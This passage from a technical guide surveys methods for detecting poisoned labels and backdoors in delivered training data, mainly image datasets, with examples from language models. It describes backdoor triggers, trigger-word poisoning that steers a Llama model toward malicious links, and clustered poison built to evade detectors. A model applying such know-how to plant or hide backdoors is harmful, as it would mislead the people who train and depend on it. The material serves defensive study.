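The cats in hats show how a trigger can be indistinguishable from a natural feature and still be detectable. Suppose the buyer's clean sample contains hardly any hats. For a photograph of a dog in a hat, the clean data may then give the set {dog} and the delivery {cat}, and the conformal test will flag the disagreement. The buyer can learn from the clean sample that hats on cats are unusual, which nobody could learn from the delivery alone. The test would also flag the delivery from the honest vendor whose photographer put hats on cats for fun. If the clean sample contained as many cats in hats as the delivery, both sets would be {cat}, and the test would find nothing.

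Knowing which vendor supplied each example can make a clean sample unnecessary. If nearly all the cats in hats came from one vendor, comparing vendors would reveal this. But if a subcontractor had spread them evenly over every vendor, the vendors would look alike, and only a clean sample would help.

Kaneko's theorem becomes useful after someone has noticed that hats affect the model. The buyer could then collect pictures that do and don't set off the backdoor, learn whether any hat works or only a red one, and search the delivery for matching photographs. (The theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, since the hats enter through the pictures and not the labels.)

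Some of these kinds of information are much harder to get than others. Building a clean sample takes careful work, and examples of the trigger may become available only after the backdoor has done harm. Assumptions about the trigger's form are easy to make, but an attacker who knows them can design a trigger that violates them. The buyer usually knows which vendor delivered each label, though merging the files can erase that record.

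## Statistical detectors tested on poisoned labels

Software can compare every item in a delivery with all the others, which no reviewer can do. The cats in hats example suggests that every such comparison depends on an assumption about how poisoned examples differ from clean ones, so a buyer needs to know what each detector computes.

Most detectors start from a representation, the list of numbers a model uses to encode an input. Photographs that the model treats as alike have similar lists. Some detectors check whether an example's label fits its representation. Others take all the examples with the same label and look for a group whose representations differ from the rest.

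### Comparing an example with its label

Neighbour disagreement is the share of similar examples that have a different label:

d(i) = (1/k) · Σ [y_j ≠ y_i]

The sum runs over the k examples j most similar to example i. The bracket equals 1 if the labels y_j and y_i differ and 0 if they match.

Suppose a photograph of a van has the label "truck", and its five nearest neighbours have the labels van, van, truck, van and van. Four of the five disagree with the photograph's label, so d is 0.8. If the annotator had correctly chosen "van", d would be 0.2. A buyer who deletes every example with d above 0.5 would delete the photograph in the first case and keep it in the second.

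Wilson proposed a version of this rule in 1972. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) applied it to the representations of neural networks. With a suitable k, the rule caught nearly all the poisoned images from two clean-label attacks and removed few clean images.

A class prototype is the average representation of all the examples with one label. The prototype test measures how much better an example matches another class than its own:

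p(i) = (similarity to the best-matching prototype) − (similarity to the prototype of its own label)

If the van has a similarity of 0.80 to the average van and 0.55 to the average truck, it scores 0.25 when labeled "truck" and zero when labeled "van". Planted labels shift the averages a little because the buyer has to calculate them from the labels as delivered. A trimmed version reduces this effect by dropping the fifth of each class furthest from its average and then recalculating the averages.

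Training loss measures how badly a trained model predicts an example's assigned label. If the model gives that label a probability q, the loss is −log q, which is about 0.05 for a probability of 95% and 3.0 for a probability of 5%. A buyer who has already trained a model can get this score with little extra computation.

Confident learning is a more elaborate use of a model's probabilities, and the standard method for finding honest mislabels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe these steps:

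1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. No example's own label then affects its prediction.
2. For each class, calculate a threshold. The threshold for "van" is the average probability of "van" among the examples with that label.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the presumed true class.
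4. If the presumed class differs from the assigned label, count the example as a probable error of that type.

If the thresholds are 0.65 for "van" and 0.80 for "truck", a photograph labelled "truck" to which the model assigns 0.70 for "van" and 0.25 for "truck" counts as a van labelled "truck". Counting all the photographs this way produces a table of confusions like the one a manager could build by rechecking them, except that the presumed true class comes from a model.

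The method assumes that the chance of each error depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues consider this reasonable for many datasets, since people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. Forty planted labels on one make of van violate the assumption, because these errors also depend on the make. The first step also protects less well against a coordinated set than against an isolated mistake. When the model predicts the label of one planted van, its training data include most of the other thirty-nine, and it may have learned from them to label vans of this make as trucks.

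### Looking for a group within a class

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, introduced a method that never checks whether a label is right:

1. Train a model on the delivered data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the examples that have it, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary most.
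4. Give each example the score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)², where R(x_i) is its representation and R̄ is the class average.
5. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted by the buyer's estimate, and train again.

The reasoning is that a trigger alone predicts the attacker's label, so a model learns to respond strongly to it. The poisoned examples then all lie on one side of the clean ones and stretch the class in that direction. In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned images were enough to install a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. The method often found every poisoned image.

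Tran and colleagues also proved that it works if

(distance between the clean and poisoned averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of a class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 11 standard deviations apart (√(6/0.05)). If forty of 10,000 photographs labelled "truck" are planted vans, the required distance is about 39. The method may work at shorter distances, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the formula shows why small sets are harder to find. A few examples have little effect on the direction in which a large class varies most.

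*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method that uses the activations in the last hidden layer of the trained model. For each label, the method compresses the activations to a few dimensions and divides the examples into two clusters. The idea is that the model classifies a real speed-limit sign by its appearance but relies on the trigger to classify a poisoned stop sign, so their activations differ.

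The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the buyer must decide whether the smaller one is suspicious. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned examples formed a small, separate cluster. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a study of medical images, flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class.

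Chen and colleagues also suggest showing people a whole cluster at once. In one test, the software made a mosaic of pictures labelled as speed limits, and every picture was visibly a stop sign with a sticky note on it.

The direction in which a class varies most may have nothing to do with poison. Trucks differ in colour and in the angle of the photograph, for instance, and this ordinary variation can be larger than anything the attacker adds. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, try to remove it first. Their method works on one class at a time:

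1. Compress the representations to fewer dimensions, because a class of 5,000 images is too small for reliable estimates in 4,096 dimensions.
2. Estimate the average and the spread of the clean examples, using statistics that a minority of bad examples cannot shift far.
3. Rescale the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. Any direction that still has unusually high variation is suspicious.
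4. Score each example with a formula that combines its overall distance from the average with its distance in the most suspicious directions, and delete those with the highest scores.

In one experiment, Hayase and colleagues added 125 poisoned images to 5,000 clean ones, creating a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. The spectral signatures method failed to remove the backdoor and deleted clean images instead, while SPECTRE removed it completely.

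These tests used images with a visible or hidden trigger. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tested the same three methods on a backdoor installed by giving 1,500 CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, without altering the images. With a faint wave pattern as the trigger, the attack still worked 86.3% of the time after activation clustering and 79.4% after spectral signatures, but only 1.7% after SPECTRE. A second trigger gave similar results. Spectral signatures also worked well against a third trigger, the weakest.

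### The same test on different representations

Spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and the original neighbour test all use a model trained on the suspect labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines how much this matters.

Dey and Islam used the label-only attack from Jha and colleagues to give wrong labels to 1,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 (3%). They attacked four pairs of classes. In the pair truck→deer, the attacker wants the model to classify a truck as a deer whenever the picture contains the wave pattern, and most of the wrong labels are "deer" labels on pictures of trucks. To judge a defence, they deleted the images it flagged, trained a new model on the rest and measured how often the backdoor still worked.

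They also measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results of the neighbour test on dog→cat, with the same labels each time.

| Representation | AUROC |
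|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Frozen public encoder | 0.967 |
| Same type of model, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The public encoder was DINOv2, which learned from a large collection of images without labels. "Frozen" means nobody trained it further on the delivered data.

The last row is a control, since a buyer with clean labels would not need a detector. Both trained models had the same design and used the same images. The difference between 0.546 and 0.995 must therefore come from the labels, not from a general weakness in the representations of models trained on labelled data.

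The test misses bad labels when it uses a model fitted to them, because training moves examples with the same label close together in the model's representation. If the model learns to label a photograph of a dog "cat", it places the photograph among the cats, where the neighbours are also labelled "cat" and the test finds no disagreement. In the worked case above, a model that had learned the wrong label might place the van next to four photographs labelled "truck" and one labelled "van", and d would drop from 0.8 to 0.2. DINOv2 was not trained on the delivered labels, so it places a photograph of a dog near other dogs whatever label the annotator gave it.

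The poisoned model's loss was a slightly better detector, with an AUROC of 0.757 on dog→cat and 0.893 on truck→deer. The model apparently still predicted the planted labels a little less well than the others, even after its representation had adapted to them.

Using the public encoder is also fairly fast. Encoding all 50,000 images took less than five minutes, about 8% of the time needed to train one model. By contrast, methods such as SPECTRE need a complete extra training run before they can score anything.

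### Why cluster-seeking methods do not gain from the frozen encoder

A better representation doesn't help every detector. Among the images labelled "cat" in the dog→cat attack, activation clustering had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's representation and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The second figure means that a planted label had only a 12% chance of being ranked as more suspicious than a clean one, much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

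Activation clustering looks for a small cluster among examples with the same label, and the spectral signatures method looks for a direction in which those examples vary unusually widely. According to Dey and Islam, the poisoned model creates these patterns as it learns the backdoor. DINOv2 has not learned the backdoor, so there is no reason to expect it to separate the planted images from the rest. It divided the images labelled "cat" 47.7% to 52.3%, perhaps by a natural difference such as pose or background.

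A buyer therefore has to match the detector to the representation. The neighbour and prototype tests need a representation that the suspect labels have not influenced, while the cluster-seeking methods need one from a model that has learned from the poisoned examples.

### How many clean images a buyer has to delete

Dey and Islam counted how many clean images each method would have to delete to catch at least 90% of the planted labels. The trimmed version of the prototype test used the frozen encoder, and the other methods used the poisoned model.

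| Method | Clean images deleted, truck→deer | Clean images deleted, dog→cat |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype test | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Training loss | 14,382 | 29,393 |

On dog→cat, SPECTRE had found only 85% of the planted labels after deleting half of every class.

SPECTRE deletes many clean images largely because the buyer doesn't know which class the attacker targeted. Its scores are comparable only within a class, so the buyer has to delete the same share of each of the ten classes, although nearly all the planted labels may be in one. When Dey and Islam gave SPECTRE the targeted class, it caught 83% of the planted labels on dog→cat and deleted only 1,739 clean images. This result is roughly as good as the prototype test's. A buyer who is mainly worried about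 false "truck" labels could get some of this benefit by checking only that class.

The comparison at 90% helps rank the methods, but a buyer who doesn't know which labels are planted cannot stop a detector at exactly that point. A practical rule is to flag every image whose label differs from the labels of more than half of its 20 nearest neighbours. With DINOv2, this rule caught 91.3% of the planted labels on truck→deer and 67.7% on dog→cat.

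### Attack success after retraining

In the main retraining experiment, Dey and Islam used the neighbour rule to decide how many images to delete and the prototype test to decide which ones. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Attack and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| truck→deer, none | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| truck→deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
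| truck→deer, prototype test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| dog→cat, none | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| dog→cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| dog→cat, prototype test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

On truck→deer, the prototype test removed the backdoor and restored almost all the accuracy lost relative to a model trained on clean labels, which reached 92.6%. On dog→cat, about a quarter of the attacks still worked. Not all of these were due to the backdoor, because a model trained on clean labels also mistook 6.1% of the same dogs for cats.

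The two pairs differ in how much the classes overlap. Dey and Islam used DINOv2 to identify each image's neighbours, then counted the images in one class that had at least half of their neighbours in the other. No truck image had that many deer neighbours, but 265 dog images had that many cat neighbours. If one of those dog images is labelled "cat", the neighbour test does not flag it.

The exact count did not predict how much of the attack would survive. The count was 72 for car→truck and 82 for cat→dog, and the defended models had attack success rates of 24.6% and 24.4%, nearly the same as for dog→cat. The evidence that a count of zero means safety comes from a single pair, although 29 of the 90 pairs in CIFAR-10 have such a count.

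For vans and trucks, the car→truck result is probably a better guide than the truck→deer result. Like people, the detectors seem to be less reliable when the two classes look alike. They work best on errors such as a truck labelled "deer", which a reviewer would rarely accept anyway.

### Why a better detection score can give a worse model

Dey and Islam show that comparing detectors by AUROC, as researchers often do, can favour the wrong one. Each test in the next table deleted the same number of images from the dog→cat data, using the same frozen encoder.

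| Test | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype test | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The prototype test leaves by far the least of the attack in place, even though it has the lowest AUROC. Confident learning has a slightly higher AUROC but leaves more than twice as much of the attack in place.

The main reason is that AUROC depends on the whole ranking, while a buyer deletes only the top of it. For example, two detectors might rank the same 1,500 planted labels and 48,500 clean ones. The first puts 1,200 of the planted labels at the top and scatters the other 300 at random through the rest, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The second puts 2,400 clean labels at the top, followed by all the planted ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the buyer deletes the 2,728 top-ranked images, the first detector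 removes about 1,209 planted labels and the second removes 328.

Average precision, another common measure, gives more weight to the top of the ranking. On dog→cat it was 0.73 for the prototype test and 0.35 for confident learning, so a buyer using it here would have correctly chosen the prototype test. It isn't fully reliable either. A finer-grained version of the neighbour test beat the simple version on both measures for both pairs compared, but left slightly more of the attack (56.9% against 53.6% on dog→cat, and 11.4% against 8.6% on truck→deer). Chance could explain differences this small. They could also arise because some planted labels contribute more to the backdoor than others, which counting the caught labels would not reveal.

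A buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure attack success directly. When choosing between detectors, they should therefore ask for results from tests in which the developer deliberately poisoned a clean dataset and measured attack success.

### From small pictures to a vendor's delivery

Dey and Islam tested one dataset of very small images, one type of model and one share of poison, with only one trigger that worked properly. DINOv2 is unusually well suited to these images. It can classify 96.3% of them correctly from their neighbours alone, without any training on the dataset. Medical scans or factory photographs might not form such clear groups, which would make the neighbour and prototype tests much less useful. The defences also did worse against an attacker who knew which test the buyer would use.

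CIFAR-10 has few honest mislabels, but a real delivery may have thousands. The invented delivery of 100,000 photographs from twenty vendors has 3,000 honest mislabels and 300 vans that one vendor labelled "truck". In the dog→cat test, the neighbour rule flagged 68% of the planted labels and about 3.5% of the clean images. If those rates held for this delivery, and the rule flagged honest mislabels as often as planted ones, it would flag about 200 planted labels, 2,000 honest mislabels and 3,400 correct labels. Fewer than 4% of the flagged labels would be planted.

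The flags are much more informative if the buyer groups them by vendor and by type of confusion, using the neighbours' most common label as the presumed true class. The responsible vendor would have about 200 flagged vans labelled "truck". Each of the others would have about three if the remaining flags were spread evenly over the 90 confusions, or about 54 if a fifth of those flags were vans labelled "truck". In either case, the difference would be obvious before anyone rechecked the photographs.

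This works only if the neighbours come from the whole delivery. The vendor responsible for the planted labels labelled 300 of its 500 vans as trucks, so a planted label would often agree with its neighbours if it were compared only with that vendor's photographs.

Forty vans of the same make could cause this problem even in the whole delivery. If the make is rare and distinctive, most of each planted van's 20 nearest neighbours may be other planted vans, so its disagreement score would be close to zero. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2022) found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that poisoned examples placed close together can defeat outlier filters based on neighbours, training loss or singular values (the basis of spectral signatures).

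One remedy is to use many more neighbours than an attacker is likely to plant. Han and colleagues, for example, ran the neighbour test with k equal to the number of examples in a class. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes flagging an example if its closest neighbours mostly have one label and those slightly further away mostly have another. This test would flag the planted vans if ordinary vans surrounded them, but it would also flag vans of one make that an honest vendor had mislabelled through a misunderstanding.

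The prototype test is less vulnerable to crowding, because forty vans hardly change the average of a class with 10,000 photographs. But it could miss a make of van that looks more like the average truck than the average van.

### Tests on text

Many text datasets have no fixed classes. When annotators write answers for a chatbot, almost every answer is unique, so a buyer can't count how many neighbours have a different label or search within one class. Captioned images have the same problem, so *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) measures how isolated each image is from the examples around it and treats the most isolated as suspicious.

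Training loss has performed badly in two recent tests on text:

- *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) poisoned 1% of 10,000 training examples to make a language model refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as deleting half at random.
- *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used the same filter on three text tasks and measured AUROCs of 0.029, 0.000 and 0.000. Nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than the clean ones.

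An AUROC of zero is as informative as an AUROC of one if the buyer knows to reverse the ranking. In the second study, deleting the examples with the lowest loss would have removed the poison almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the planted labels tended to have a higher loss, so the same rule would have tended to keep them. The direction probably depends on how easy the poison is to learn. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* explains its result by noting that a model learns to refuse more easily than to write a full answer. A buyer who doesn't know what the attacker wants can't tell in advance which end of the ranking to delete.

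General-purpose filters for unusual text have not done much better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such filters, along with a language model that judged the quality of each example, on poisoned contributions to a crowdsourced dataset. The filters examined the questions, the answers, or both together, and most combinations of filter and text found no poisoned examples.

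The most encouraging results come from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*. They poisoned 10% of the data in four question-answering datasets, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on each, and compared three filters. CUBE clusters the model's representations. GraCeFul clusters gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. GradSentry, their own method, scores each gradient separately by how evenly the change is spread over different directions, on the theory that a poisoned example has to teach both the ordinary task and the backdoor.

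The table shows results for WebQA, one of the datasets, with an inserted word as the trigger. Without a filter, the attack worked 84.6% of the time. The third column is calculated from the recall and the F1 score (a combination of recall and precision) that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Filter | Poison found | Share of flags that were poison | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | 35% | 0% |
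| GraCeFul | 88.5% | 100% | 0% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 56% | 0% |

GraCeFul missed more than a tenth of the poisoned examples, yet the backdoor disappeared completely, presumably because too few were left for the model to learn it. CUBE had clearly higher recall, but it flagged nearly two clean examples for every poisoned one, and the model trained after its filtering was slightly less accurate.

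This attack was much easier to notice than most attacks a buyer has to worry about. Every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A reviewer would probably have rejected any of them on sight, and a search for repeated sentences would have found the whole set.

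## Retraining tests that measure what a group of examples does

The forty white vans are a problem because of their effect on the trained model, which a buyer can try to measure directly. The simplest test is to train one model on the whole delivery and another on everything except one vendor's photographs, then test both on the same pictures. If the first model labels 30% of white vans as trucks and the second labels only 4% that way, that vendor's data probably caused the difference. The buyer can run this test without knowing which labels are wrong or what they have in common.

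### Training with and without one source

With twenty vendors, this test takes 21 training runs. Leaving out each of 100,000 photographs in turn would take 100,001. *LoRIF* (2026) trained 2,550 small language models to measure the effects of 50 examples. It trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, and did this 50 times.

The repeats are necessary because training results vary with random factors, such as the order of the data and the model's initial parameters. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports three training runs with identical settings, in which the strength of one learned behaviour was 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7. A buyer who saw a drop from 1.0 to 0.4 after leaving out a vendor's data could easily have concluded that the data had strengthened the behaviour.

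*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the result of one run as

f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

where S is the training data, ξ stands for the random choices in training, F(S) is the average result over many runs and ε is the noise. All the test pictures share the same run, so their noise is correlated. Testing one model on more pictures therefore removes only part of the noise, and the buyer has to train more models.

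Suppose the share of white vans that a model calls trucks varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about seven points. A buyer who tests twenty vendors and wants at most a 5% chance of blaming an honest one would have to ignore drops smaller than about 20 points. Using five runs for each version of the dataset, 105 in all, lowers that threshold to about nine points.

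Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, use this kind of comparison to define influence. A group of examples is influential if someone could easily tell from the model's behaviour whether the training data had included it. They measure this by

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where α is the chance of wrongly concluding that the group was missing, β is the chance of failing to notice that it was missing, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. If α is 5% and β is 20%, μ is about 2.5. If leaving out the group makes no difference, μ is zero.

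Panda and colleagues also explain why the average change isn't always enough. Removing one example might raise accuracy by 0.1 points in every run, while removing another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten. Both changes average 0.1 points, but a buyer who trains only once would probably notice no effect from removing the second. Measuring μ by retraining takes hundreds of runs, so it is practical only for small models or a few suspicious sources.

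### Effects that the comparison misses

The test fails if nobody checks the behaviour that the attacker changed. Suppose a general test set contains 1,000 vans, including five of the targeted make. A model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point of accuracy on vans, which could easily be noise. Backdoors are even harder to detect, and Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss them.

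A buyer who doesn't know what to test could start by running both models on the photographs from the vendor they left out. If that vendor put stickers on stop signs and labelled them "speed limit", the full model would probably repeat the wrong label and the model trained without that vendor would not. This should work for many attacks that change labels, but it would do little against a clean-label attack on one particular picture that isn't in the delivery.

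Leaving out one source also reveals little if several sources carry the same poison. If a subcontractor has planted 15 labels in each of twenty vendors' deliveries, dropping one vendor still leaves 285 of the 300 poisoned labels, and the model may behave almost exactly as before. The buyer could leave out several vendors at once, but this requires testing more combinations and removes more good data.

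Training on one vendor's data alone may take less compute than the full test, but it can give the wrong answer. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when the patch was added. When they also trained it on 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

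Their explanation is that, in the poisoned data, every picture of 0 to 4 has both the patch and the label "7", so the network can connect the label with the shapes of those digits and mostly ignore the patch. The clean pictures show the same shapes with other labels, which makes the patch a better predictor of "7". Adding correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the effect depended on the kind of clean data and not just the amount.

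A vendor's data could pass a test when tested alone and still create a backdoor once the buyer merges it with data from others. Comparing models trained on the full mixture with and without the vendor's data avoids this problem.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate what would happen if the buyer removed an example, without training another model. They calculate how the result would change if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolate to removing it completely. For a group of m examples, the estimate is

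I = ∇f · H⁻¹ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_m)

where each g is the direction in which one example pushes the model's parameters, H describes how strongly the rest of the data resists a push, and ∇f converts the change in parameters into a change in the result of interest, such as the model's score for "truck" on a photograph of a white van. A group's estimated influence is therefore just the sum of its members' influences.

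Because the examples' effects add up, a coordinated set can matter even if each example does almost nothing. If 300 planted labels each raise the "truck" score by 0.01, together they raise it by 3. If 300 accidental mislabels each changed the score by 0.01 in a random direction, they would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by a total of about 0.17 (0.01 × √300).

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested whether these sums are accurate. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. In most groups, the examples had something in common, such as similar features. They removed each group, retrained the model, and compared the real change with the estimate. The estimates put the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to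 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect.

One reason is that similar examples can stand in for one another. If the buyer removes one planted van, the other 39 still teach the model the same error, so each van seems unimportant. For m identical copies of one example, Koh and colleagues showed that the effect is approximately

I / (1 − m·h)

where h measures how strongly one copy affects the model's fit to that example. With 40 copies and an h of 0.02, the denominator is 0.2, so the real effect is about five times the estimate. The correction is largest when few other examples resemble the group, as with a rare make of van. A ranking by estimated influence could therefore place the vans too low. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial cases in which the estimate had the wrong sign.

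They also applied the method to real sources of data. In MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they estimated how each crowdworker's examples influenced the model's performance. The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects was between 0.77 and 0.86. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict their influence. Some workers improved performance on one genre of text and lowered it on another, which an overall score would not show.

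All these tests used simple models, for which training has a single best solution. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that influence calculations for neural networks can measure something different from the effect of real retraining. Estimates also vary between runs. When Panda and colleagues swapped the order of two training examples, the one that moved later got a much lower influence score.

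The f-INE method avoids hundreds of retrainings by taking many measurements during one training run. At each of 100 points in the run, it measures how far a batch of examples pushes the model towards a chosen answer, with and without the suspected example. It then compares the full distributions of the two sets of measurements, not just their averages.

To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues added 50 instructions with subtly negative answers about Joe Biden to a training set for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. More than 60% of these examples were in the fifth of the data that f-INE ranked as most influential, compared with 44% for an older method, LESS, and an expected 20% for a random ranking. The method narrows the search, but a reviewer would still have to read a fifth of the dataset and would miss more than a third of the poison. The method also needed test questions about Biden, which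 a buyer would think to ask only if they already suspected the subject.

For a buyer with twenty vendors, a sensible compromise may be to estimate each vendor's influence on many test pictures, then retrain without the data from the few vendors that look suspicious.

### Searching for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't need a suspected vendor or a test question. It relies on their assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature as

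s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is how confidently the model gives an example with that feature its assigned label, on average, after training on k other examples that have the feature. In one experiment, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same label. As more of these images entered the training data, models became steadily more confident about the label of the remaining ones, while their confidence about clean images hardly changed.

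The buyer doesn't know which images share a trigger, so the method has to find the group as well:

1. Train many models, each on a random half of the data, and record how confidently each model gives every example its assigned label.
2. For each example, estimate how much the presence of every other example raises or lowers that confidence.
3. Search for a group of examples that raise one another's confidence more than other examples do. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the program starts with a random group and swaps members as long as this improves the total. It does so 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
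4. Give each example a score based on how often it ends up in one of these groups, delete the tenth of the data with the highest scores, and train again.

The planted vans should form such a group. Training on each one makes the model more confident that other vans of that make are trucks, which is how those vans are labeled in the delivery. An isolated honest mislabel has no other examples that make the model more confident in its wrong label.

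Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoors in CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small models for each. The table covers two of these backdoors and shows accuracy on images with the trigger. ISPL (Inverse Self-Paced Learning) is an earlier defence also based on how examples affect a model.

| Defence | Wrong labels, 1.5% poisoned | Correct labels, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 52.1% |
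| SPECTRE | 20.2% | 52.3% |
| ISPL | 86.2% | 71.3% |
| Feature strength | 85.1% | 84.7% |

In all eight cases, accuracy on triggered images was at least 83% after filtering. Ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, partly because the method deleted many clean images. When 1.5% of the data was poisoned, at least 85% of the deleted images must have been clean. ISPL did slightly better in the six easier cases, so training 100,000 models seems worthwhile mainly against the harder attacks.

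The method can also fail when an attacker plants too many poisoned examples. In one test, 5% of the images were poisoned, and a random half of the data still contained about 1,250 of them. That was more than enough to create the backdoor, so adding one more poisoned image made no difference, and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. The strength estimates separated poisoned from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61, which rose to 0.99 when each subset held 30% of the data instead of 50%. A buyer who doesn't know how much poison to expect would have to try several subset sizes.

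A strong natural feature can cause a false alarm. Khaddaj and colleagues mention that adding one photograph of a rare dog breed can quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, whereas adding another photograph with sky in it does very little. A set of correctly labelled pictures of a rare breed might therefore look much like a backdoor. The method always finds a strongest feature, so it would delete a tenth of the examples even from a clean dataset. Deleting the rare breed's pictures would make the model worse at recognising that breed.

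It may be better to show a reviewer the whole flagged group, as Chen and colleagues suggested for activation clustering. The reviewer could easily clear forty correctly labelled dogs, but the cats in hats would still be a problem.

The full method takes too much computation for large models. Training on random subsets of vendors instead of random subsets of photographs would take less. With twenty vendors, there would be only twenty effects to estimate for each test picture, so perhaps a few hundred runs would be enough. Nobody seems to have tested this against planted labels.

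### Finding a clean subset

Zeng and colleagues designed the META-SIFT program for a narrower task. It looks for a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean, which other defences can use for comparison.

The idea is to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. A model trained on correctly labelled photographs would predict "van" for the planted vans, and so do badly on their "truck" labels. Trying every possible split is impossible, so the program gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually:

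1. Train a model on all the data for one pass.
2. Go through the data again in small batches. For each batch, make a trial update to the model, adjust the weights so that low-weight examples are the ones the model predicts badly, and then update the model using the new weights.
3. Repeat this with different random seeds to get several models and sets of weights.
4. Randomly crop, rotate, flip and blur the images, weight them with each model, and average the results.
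5. Keep the examples with the highest average weights in each class.

Zeng and colleagues used the program to choose 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under twelve different attacks. It chose no poisoned images in any of the tests, although the attacks had poisoned between 10% and 33% of the targeted class, or 20% of the whole dataset. Five simpler methods usually chose some poisoned images, and in several cases did worse than choosing at random.

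The purity of the trusted images matters because one poisoned image among 100 can ruin a detector, as the earlier inspection tests showed. Other defences are nearly as fragile. After one backdoor-removal method was applied using 1,000 clean images, the attack still succeeded 12.6% of the time, but it succeeded 81.8% of the time when eight of the 1,000 were poisoned. The detector that needs 100 clean images caught 88.5% of the poison from a standard backdoor attack when it used images chosen by META-SIFT, compared with 89.3% when it used images known to be clean.

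The program becomes less reliable when the buyer asks for more images. On a dataset of traffic signs, it could select about 4,000 clean images, or 10% of the data, when the attacker had changed labels in one direction. For a clean-label backdoor, precision stayed high only up to about 2,000 images. The selected images are also likely to be typical, because the program tends to select examples that the model predicts well. They might include few or no vans of a rare make, and would then be little help in finding the forty planted ones.

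### Starting from confirmed poison

META-SIFT identifies clean examples, but a buyer who has already caught some poison can search for more of it. The SAGE method of Han and colleagues needs only 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It doesn't retrain the buyer's model to find the rest. It uses a separate model, trained on another set of images, to measure how similar each candidate is to the verified ones. The score for candidate i is

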